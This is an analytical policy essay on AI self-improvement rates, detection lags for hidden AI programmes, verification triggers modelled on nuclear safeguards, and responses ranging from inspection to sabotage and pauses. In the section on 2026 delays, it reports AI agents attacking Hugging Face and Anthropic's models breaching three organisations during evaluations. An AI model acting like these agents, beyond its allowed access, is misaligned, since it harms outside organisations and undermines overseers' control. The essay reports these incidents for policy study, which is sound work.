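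Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. They track algorithmic efficiency, which rises as researchers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if:

*e*₁ + (*e*₂ × *e*₃) > 1

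Here *e*₁ is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate at which researchers find new improvements. It is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, because good ideas get harder to find. In the loop through AI itself, *e*₂ is the effect of more capable AI on the rate of improvement, and *e*₃ is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. If the sum stays below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the acceleration fades. So full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee an explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good assumed in 1965 that it would lead to one.

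The paper then roughly quantifies the condition, using an index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and finds that the effect is growing.

At 9%, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Even a loop that falls short of sustaining itself could take away most of an authority's time to respond. If the human and computing effort going into research keeps growing steadily, training compute stays fixed, and the elasticities do not change, the paper's equations imply that algorithms would eventually improve 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as they would without help from AI. At a strength of 0.8 the multiple would be 5, and at 0.9 it would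 be 10.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI helps with some parts of model-building more than others. If some code runs at half its possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and then that source of progress is used up. A spurt could end well short of superintelligence and still take a hidden model past a threshold for cyber attack. Fast progress is especially plausible in coding, because software can check whether the answers are right.

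The futurist Ramez Naam also thinks the loop is too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be 5–10 times stronger, while the 9% and 15% figures imply only about 1.7 times. If Naam is right, authorities have a long time to watch the loop strengthen, but a 1.7-fold gap could close after a few good models. Both calculations use thin data. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which can be far too optimistic. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR found that the company as a whole was progressing only about twice as fast.

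They also disagree about whether progress has accelerated. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam as seeing no sign yet, in September, that the rate was increasing. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Both could be partly right, because a new kind of model can raise the pace once, after which progress is steady at the higher rate, whereas a feedback loop would keep raising it.

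METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence of a loop so far. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other uncertainties, METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A burst of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted.

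There are reasons to discount the finding. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Dean Ball reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some researchers complained about a lack of rigour, due largely to the redactions, while others argued that Anthropic's gains seem to come from spending on computing power that is growing even faster. METR's statement about training compute does not fully answer the second complaint, because most research computing may be used for experiments. METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. I don't expect the argument over the finding to end before other companies allow a similar study.

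Other limits would hurt a hidden programme more than an open one. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but that a lack of data in other fields may hold it back. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* goes further and argues that general superintelligence will need experience of real problems, gained slowly and expensively by putting AI to work in the world. A secret laboratory would miss most of the experience that a company with millions of users gets every day.

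Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more AI agents in parallel solves many problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones. If so, nobody could cause an intelligence explosion just by buying chips. But these diminishing returns would also shrink the advantage of a rival with a hundred times as many chips, so a small hidden programme would not fall as far behind.

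The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although Infobae notes that METR had little confidence in this conclusion. After METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within 6–12 months and called for a pause, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

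The table shows how much these views matter to an authority. It reuses the response time from the first hypothetical case, which was 30 days to agree and 45 days for the measure to work. Except in the first row, it also assumes that harm becomes irreversible after two further doublings of the time horizon. The number of doublings is invented.

| Assumed pace | *H* | Longest acceptable detection lag |
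|---|---|---|
| Two months to superintelligence (*AI 2040*) | 61 days | None, since the response is 14 days late even with instant detection |
| Doubling every 2 months | 122 days | 47 days |
| Doubling every 4 months | 243 days | 168 days |
| Doubling every 7 months | 426 days | 351 days |

Naam's view fits the third row, or the fourth if progress slows. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues fits the third row for now, but if the loop strengthens, the second row could apply, and the acceptable lag would fall by almost three-quarters. In the *AI 2040* case, better detection alone can't help. The authority would have to decide before the crossing or act on a lower threshold.

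An authority can choose a target without settling the dispute. thezvi sensibly suggests that a plan is bad if it needs more time than the fast forecasts allow, or if it fails when events take longer. A detection lag of about six weeks would meet the requirement in every row except the first. For some harms, the dispute hardly matters. If a model can already break into hardened systems, *H* depends on how soon its owner chooses to use it, regardless of the pace of research.

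### How late people learned in 2026

Some actual delays from the 2026 incidents can be compared with these targets. Hugging Face itself detected and contained the July attack by OpenAI's agents. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breach was in April.

| Event | Start | Who learned, and when | Delay |
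|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | The public, from Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days |
| Same attack | 11 July | OpenAI, that its own agents were probably responsible, 20 July | 9 days |
| Same attack | 11 July | The public, from OpenAI, 21 July | 10 days |
| Breaches by Anthropic's models | April | The public, from Anthropic, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Internal use of Claude Mythos | First internal release | The US government | About a month |
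| Faster research at Anthropic | 15 July, the date by which METR thinks a crossing plausible | Anthropic's own finding that it had met its threshold, 10 November | 118 days |

The Mythos figure comes from a remark by Dave Kasten, not from Anthropic or the government. This delay also differs from the others because nobody had been attacked and Anthropic may have had no duty to tell the government.

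The last row directly concerns a capability threshold and is the hardest to interpret. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the wording through three versions of Anthropic's investor prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

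The 118 days may overstate the lag, because most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic's declaration also does not rest on the models it had already observed. But METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's unpublished August report, just below the threshold of 2. An outsider with only the public documents would have had less warning. According to Infobae, the technical report for one released model, Haiku 5.5, gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

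Anthropic said on 10 November that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the finding, so the decision time had only begun. However, its policy had already described some of the response measures, including better protection against theft and close monitoring of its own AI development.

The acceptable lag in the second row of the earlier table is 47 days, so the delays of 118 days and of three to four months would both be too long. With a doubling every four months, all the delays would be acceptable. The attack on Hugging Face came to light fastest because its victim had its own security staff.

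These companies chose to disclose, so their delays are not a sound estimate for a developer that wanted to hide, whose delay could be much longer or never end. The sample is also biased towards short delays, because undiscovered incidents cannot appear in it. However, part of each delay had nothing to do with secrecy. OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents' work, and Anthropic had trouble telling how fast its own research was moving. A covert developer would face the same difficulties, probably with fewer people to look into them. It might therefore not know that it had crossed a threshold, in which case a spy or informant inside the programme would have nothing to report.

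The Hugging Face case also suggests that an attack will often become known even if the attacker says nothing, although it may not be clear whose model was responsible. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, quoted by Common Dreams, concluded that governments need to see what companies are building and can't depend on the companies to tell them. That is right for known companies, and a right to see inside them would have shortened the delay over Mythos, but it would not help find a laboratory that no government knew about.

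### When it pays to wait

An authority can also respond too soon, and a pause sets back an innocent developer as much as a guilty one. If models' time horizons double every four months, a developer that stops for six weeks after a false alarm falls behind its competitors by a factor of about 1.3. It would have good reason to cooperate less the next time. If the accused is a state, it may see the accusation as a pretext and leave the agreement, which would also end the inspections.

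Evidence often improves quickly in the early weeks. METR's understanding of what might slow progress at Anthropic changed several times during its 11 weeks there, so a verdict after the second week might well have been different. Waiting can also help investigators find the rest of a hidden programme. If they raid the first site they discover, the raid will alert people at the other sites, who may move the model weights before anyone looks for them.

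Ball, writing in a personal capacity, worries more broadly about hasty policy. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he accepts that people must keep practical control over AI development and supports laws to ensure it. But he thinks fear of self-improving AI is turning into hostility towards any use of AI to improve AI, though this is a long-standing practice. He warns that the resulting policies could block progress in fields such as biomedicine and be made without regard for the harm to economic growth and national security. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have received a treatment that was never developed.

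His argument is strong against a permanent ban based on a single alarming trend, but weaker against a short pause in one training run. The losses from a pause are known, and the authority can end it as soon as the evidence turns out to be wrong. Sabotaging a foreign data centre is at the other extreme, because the attacker can't undo it and the victim may retaliate. An authority with 60 days left could reasonably order the pause on weak evidence in the first week, then spend most of the remaining time checking the evidence before doing anything irreversible.

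## How a monitoring regime would write its trigger, and what would follow

Nuclear inspectors have used a written trigger for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its rules set how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors should notice the loss.

The 2022 edition of the *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, which partly explains why 8 kg is more than the roughly 6 kg in the Nagasaki bomb. They are also partly a matter of convention. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council,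 an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could make a bomb with a fraction of 8 kg, but the IAEA kept its figure.

The deadline depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Material | Time to convert it | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
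| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For metal, the time allowed for detecting a diversion is longer than the conversion time, so inspectors could meet their goal and still learn of the diversion after the bomb parts had been made.

### What carries over to AI

The IAEA can act on missing plutonium without first finding a bomb, and the state then has to explain where the plutonium went. An AI regime could treat missing chips the same way, without proving what anybody had built with them.

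Setting the deadline by the form of the material also makes sense for AI. A warehouse of undeclared chips is like low-enriched uranium, because its owners still have a lot of work to do before they have a dangerous model. A finished dangerous model is more like plutonium metal, so inspectors should check most often wherever a developer keeps the weights of one.

A regime could even calculate a significant quantity of chips. If *F* is the banned amount of training computation, *s* the working speed of one chip and *t* the time between inspections, the number of chips that could complete a banned run between two visits is:

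*N* = *F* / (*s* × *t*)

If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, the strictest in the draft agreements, and each chip is an H100 running at 40% utilisation, *N* is about 960 chips for monthly inspections, 320 for quarterly ones and 80 for yearly ones. A regime with few inspectors would therefore have to look for much smaller clusters.

The regime would have to lower *F* as algorithms improved, whereas the critical mass of plutonium has not changed since 1945. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, 96 chips could do what had previously taken 960.

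A more serious difference is that model weights can be copied. Nuclear accounting works because diverted plutonium is missing from the store where inspectors last weighed it. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. Seizing a server that holds stolen weights is also less useful than seizing 8 kg of stolen plutonium, because there may be other copies of the weights. The regime can keep accounts of chips, but it has to guard weights in another way, such as by monitoring every connection out of the building.

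Even for chips, accounting has limits, as it does for nuclear material. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be as large as 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, which is why the IAEA also uses seals and cameras. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If its records were accurate to within 1%, the unexplained 1% could include 13 undeclared training runs of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors at large sites would therefore have to examine individual jobs as well as totals.

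### A trigger in three tiers

The table is an illustration, not a rule from any treaty. It uses the 10^24 FLOP limit and 16-chip threshold from the draft by Scher and colleagues, sets the significant quantity at 1,000 chips, and assumes the regime has published a list of dangerous capabilities like those in OpenAI's Critical definitions.

| Finding | Inquiry | Serious concern | Critical threat |
|---|---|---|---|
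| Undeclared chips | 17 to 1,000 H100-equivalents missing | More than 1,000 missing, or an undeclared cluster of more than 16 | Not on this evidence alone |
| Run above the limit | Power use does not match the declared work | Strong evidence of an unauthorised run | The run continues after an order to stop |
| Listed capability | One credible report | Two independent pieces of evidence | Inspectors reproduce the result in a concealed model, or obtain authentic test logs |
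| Refusal of inspection | Late or incomplete answers | No entry within 48 hours of a formal demand | Refusal, plus a serious finding in another row |
| **Response** | Written questions, with a week to reply | Immediate demand for entry; the owner preserves logs and weights and suspends the suspect work | Shutdown of the cluster, control of the weights, notice to all member governments |

The last entry in the refusal row is the most debatable. A state may bar inspectors because a building holds military secrets unrelated to AI, and this rule could still put the building in the top tier. But if refusal could never lead to the top tier, any owner could avoid that tier by keeping inspectors out. A reasonable compromise is to let refusal justify only measures that the authority can reverse, such as cutting the power.

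A state that has joined the regime might keep 3,000 H100s in a former cold store. On day 0, an audit of serial numbers shows that the chips are missing. This is immediately a serious concern, but inspectors don't know where to demand entry. On day 20, electricity records and infrared images point to the cold store, which draws a steady 3 megawatts. The inspectors ask to go in, and the state refuses, citing defence work. When the 48 hours run out on day 22, the case becomes a critical threat, even though no one has seen a model.

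Three thousand chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in 9.6 days, so the programme could have finished two banned runs before the regime located the cluster. The inspectors should therefore assume that a trained model exists and that copies may be elsewhere. Shutting down the cluster would prevent the next run, but finding the weights would be more urgent.

In the second invented case, a well-known company has declared all its chips and has a licence for its latest training run, so the chip and computation rows stay empty. An employee tells the authority that in June the resulting model passed the listed threshold for automating AI research, and that the company reported a lower score. This one credible report is enough to open an inquiry. The company hands over its test logs within the week, but three weeks of June are missing, and a second employee from another team independently confirms the first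 one's account. That makes the case a serious concern. Inspectors then run the test on the saved model and find that it does pass the threshold.

This is a critical threat too, but it calls for different measures. The authority knows where the weights are, a court can enforce its orders, and the company wants to stay in business. Stopping internal use of the model would remove most of the threat, and there would be no reason to switch off a data centre that also serves millions of customers. A regime that defined its trigger only by chips and FLOP would never have reacted to this company.

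### How sure the authority has to be

Suppose investigators have a list of 200 suspect sites, two of which hide real programmes. Their test catches 90% of real programmes and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites. On average it flags 1.8 real programmes and 9.9 innocent sites, so a flagged site has only about a 15% chance of hiding a real programme. The chance is this low because innocent sites outnumber real programmes by 99 to one.

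Applying a second, independent test of equal quality to the flagged sites leaves, on average, 1.62 real programmes and about 0.5 innocent sites still flagged. The chance that a flagged site has a real programme rises to about 77%, and a third test would raise it to 98%. But each additional test could also miss a real programme. The chance of missing at least one of the two programmes is 19% with one test, 34% with two and 47% with three.

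Independence between tests is hard to achieve. A cryptocurrency mine may look like a hidden data centre in both satellite data and electricity records. If the second test also flagged half of the innocent sites that the first had flagged, for the same reason, a site flagged by both would have only a 25% chance of being guilty. Two tests of different kinds, such as a power reading and a witness, provide stronger evidence than two ways of measuring heat.

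The same calculation applies to a refusal of entry. If 80% of real programmes and 20% of innocent sites would refuse, a refusal after one positive test raises the probability from 15% to 42%. The increase is substantial, but the owner is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

How much certainty is enough depends on what the authority means to do. Let *B* be the harm that a response prevents at a guilty site and *C* the harm it does at an innocent one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of guilt, *p*, satisfies:

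*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

With an invented value of 100 for *B*, the standards of proof come out as follows:

| Response | Harm if the site is innocent (*C*) | Probability needed | Enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 5 | 5% | One positive test |
| Temporary shutdown | 50 | 33% | Two independent tests |
| Sabotage of a foreign site | 900 | 90% | Three independent tests |

Much of the disagreement about proof comes from disagreement about the value of *B*. Someone who believes that a hidden superintelligence could kill everybody will put *B* far above 100. If *B* were 100,000, the threshold for sabotage would be a probability of only 0.9%, and every site on the original list would already qualify. Scher and colleagues reason from stakes of this size, arguing that even a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable. But a government whose data centre had been blown up on a 1% probability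 would be unlikely to accept the calculation. It would also put its own value on *C*, which should include the chance of a war.

### Inspection at short notice

The mildest response to a serious concern is an inspection. The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, which takes place at short notice. The convention's executive council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. Inspection is therefore the default, and an accused state cannot block it with the support of just a few allies.

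Members have still never used the procedure, perhaps partly because of the risks to the accuser. A government that asks for an inspection may have to reveal what its spies know, and it can expect a request to inspect its own sites in return. The inspection may also find nothing because a hidden programme has cleared out its laboratory in time, and that result would come close to an official finding of innocence.

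The convention's timetable would be too slow for AI. An inspected state can delay entry until 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, and it gets at least 12 hours' notice of the arrival. Chemical equipment is hard to remove in four or five days and may leave traces, but the owner of a model could send its weights elsewhere within hours. The convention also lets the host protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, which in an AI laboratory would hide what the inspectors had come to see. An AI version would have to preserve the site's logs and block its outgoing connections from the moment of the demand, perhaps through monitoring devices that the owner had accepted in advance.

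States would worry about what else those devices revealed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgements, not scientific ones, about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides had other disputes as well, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

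Daley mainly argues that better verification can make agreement harder. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector may need to know how many chips a cluster has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same data could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, or which sites do military work. Better AI analysis makes this worse, because a rival can store records that look harmless today and extract more from them later.

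He argues that this creates a loop. Fear of spying leads a state to release less data, which makes its rival less certain about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. Some of these demands will be sincere, and others will be attempts to kill the agreement. For example, opponents of the test ban emphasised that a state could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity. The technique was real, but its success depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction.

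This is a persuasive account of how negotiations might fail. It is less certain that better monitoring would make things worse overall, because a device that verifies one narrow fact could replace inspectors who see everything. Daley himself wants monitoring channels to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and to let the inspected party check what information passed through them. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but concedes that nobody has shown such methods would work across a whole regime against a hostile state.

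There is a case for writing the trigger so that inspectors ask narrow questions first, such as whether a cluster performed more than 10^24 FLOP on one job. That question needs only a yes or no, and the regime can save demands for code and logs until it has a reason to make them. There is also a case for joint testing before anyone negotiates the trigger's numbers. A group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, in which agencies and companies test what a monitoring system can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

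### Sanctions, shutdown and sabotage

Inspection only establishes facts. Daley remarks that if a prohibited run is already over and the model has been copied, a regime that detects it "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants members to agree on graduated penalties beforehand, such as closer inspection or loss of access to each other's markets.

Scher and colleagues also begin with ordinary pressure, such as economic sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. They prefer to persuade states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Sanctions suit a state that is hesitating to join. They are weaker against a cluster that already has its chips, because an embargo mainly stops the owner from replacing chips or adding more, and the owner may need the cluster for only a few weeks.

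Shutdown is faster. In the monitored facilities that the draft requires, members could halt forbidden work and keep permitted services running. At a site outside the system, the draft would let the coalition disrupt the development of superintelligence "if needed". Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because restraint by some countries would otherwise only let others take the lead. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

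It is hard to say who would order a shutdown when the suspect is a powerful state. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, and they are also the two states most able to run a large covert programme. The draft supports independent verification by both, so each could catch the other. But it is difficult to see how a council of two would then vote to shut down a member's programme.

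Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the threat of sabotage, which needs no vote. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) list methods that range from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a physical strike on a data centre. They argue that a state's bid for AI dominance threatens everyone else, because the state may dominate its rivals if it keeps control of its AI, and they are in danger as well if it loses control. They believe that the great powers are already close to this kind of deterrence, which they compare to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

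One danger is escalation. A state that finds its training run corrupted may not know who did it or whether more is coming, and may retaliate against the wrong country. A physical attack on its territory could start a war. The threat may also encourage the behaviour it is supposed to deter, since a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres or put them underground.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states can make the arrangement safer. They recommend that rivals explain in advance which steps would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities, and give each other some visibility into them. They also see the alternative to deterrence as an unrestrained race, in which a state that fears being overtaken may be tempted to strike before it is too late. Covert interference with a training run is much less severe than such a strike.

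Those safeguards make more sense for a known project than for a hidden one. A state that conceals a cluster will not choose the site to protect people nearby, and the best hiding place may be a busy industrial district. It also cannot be open about a cluster it denies having. Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical problem, but they class setting escalation thresholds and watching rival projects as open-ended problems, and these make up most of the work of dealing with covert programmes.

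Sabotage also does little to stop the use of a finished model if the owner has kept other copies. A government would then be risking war mostly to delay the next model.

### When proof brings no action

Even clear proof of a violation may bring no response. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the American arms control agency, raised this problem in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Negotiators were then preoccupied with whether they could detect a secret nuclear test. Iklé pointed out that a potential violator also considers what the other side would do after detecting one. If the violator expects it to do very little, the risk of discovery is not much of a deterrent.

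If a regime has a 90% chance of detecting a hidden programme, but only a 20% chance of responding effectively once it has, the owner faces an 18% chance of losing the programme. Raising the chance of detection to 99% with better instruments would increase this to about 20%. Raising the chance of an effective response to 60% with the original instruments would increase it to 54%.

North Korea shows how long the gap can be. In 1992, IAEA analysis of North Korean plutonium did not match the country's declaration. The agency demanded access to two more sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council. Detecting and reporting the discrepancy had taken the agency about a year. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the known plutonium programme for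 about eight years, but North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Governments would have extra excuses for delaying a response to an AI violation. A hidden model may have hurt nobody yet. The best evidence may come from a spy whom the accuser can't expose, or from a test whose meaning experts dispute. Leaders who had staked their reputation on the agreement would be reluctant to announce that it had failed, and companies that sell to the accused country would urge patience. A violator can encourage the delay by admitting a small fault and offering talks.

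One remedy is to make action the default. Under the illustrative trigger, a critical finding could lead to a 14-day power cut at a cluster unless three-quarters of the members voted against it, much as the chemical weapons treaty treats requests for inspection. Members would still have to agree on anything harsher, but the cluster would be off while they decided. The timing condition would then include less time for decisions. False alarms would also do more harm, so this default suits measures that are easy to undo and should never apply to sabotage.

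Automatic measures work only if someone can carry them out. A regulator can order an electricity company to disconnect a building in its own country, but such an order is unlikely to shut down a hidden cluster on a military base in a nuclear-armed state. Iklé's question still has no good answer for that case.

### A waiting period that needs no proof

A rule could also avoid the problem by applying to every new frontier model, dangerous or not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed such a rule on 30 November 2026 in his essay on pacing. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2 December 2026) reported that he wants Congress to consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases, because only a law would bind every developer.

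The pause addresses automated AI research, the threshold that is hardest to see from outside. An authority would have two or three months to find out whether a model could speed up research dangerously, instead of having to show that it could. During that time, the developer could still test the model and work on its safety. If governments need 30 days to agree and another 45 to act, as assumed earlier, a 60-day pause would end 15 days too soon even if they learned of the danger on the first day. A 90-day pause would leave them 15 days to detect it.

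Companies could keep working with older models during the pause. But the pause would be longer than the 49-day median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier models in 2026. At that pace, a company would often have another model ready before it could use the last one for research, which would weaken the feedback loop without ending it.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, and the wait could grow. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check whether the company keeps to this. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides where safety work ends and capability work begins. Embedded evaluators with access to usage records could check the dates,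 though they would still have to judge what qualifies for the exemption. A law would also need to define when a model counts as new. Otherwise, a company could use an early version while continuing to call the model unfinished.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the big companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, and that the approach would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. He objects to the whole plan, which also includes risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, rather than to the pause specifically.

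He has a point about audits and evaluators, whose cost does not shrink much with the size of the company. His objection to the pause is weaker, since waiting takes no extra staff, although a start-up with little cash might suffer more from a lost quarter than Anthropic would. Congress could meet most of the objection by applying the rules only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does. But that would exempt small models, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, particularly ones that users can download and alter.

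In September, Sacks said that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability gives a company with customers and assets a strong reason to be careful, without requiring officials to judge its models. It does little against a covert programme, because a court needs an injury and an identifiable defendant.

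That month he also argued about China, telling CBS News, "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Amodei also rejects a full pause, and his proposal is much narrower. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not closely follow what American companies do. It concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. If much of China's progress does come from following American companies, slowing those companies would slow Chinese developers too.

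A covert programme may be in the same position. One that depends on stolen weights or published methods would slow down somewhat when its sources did, but one with its own chips and ideas would gain up to 90 days on each generation of models. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing.
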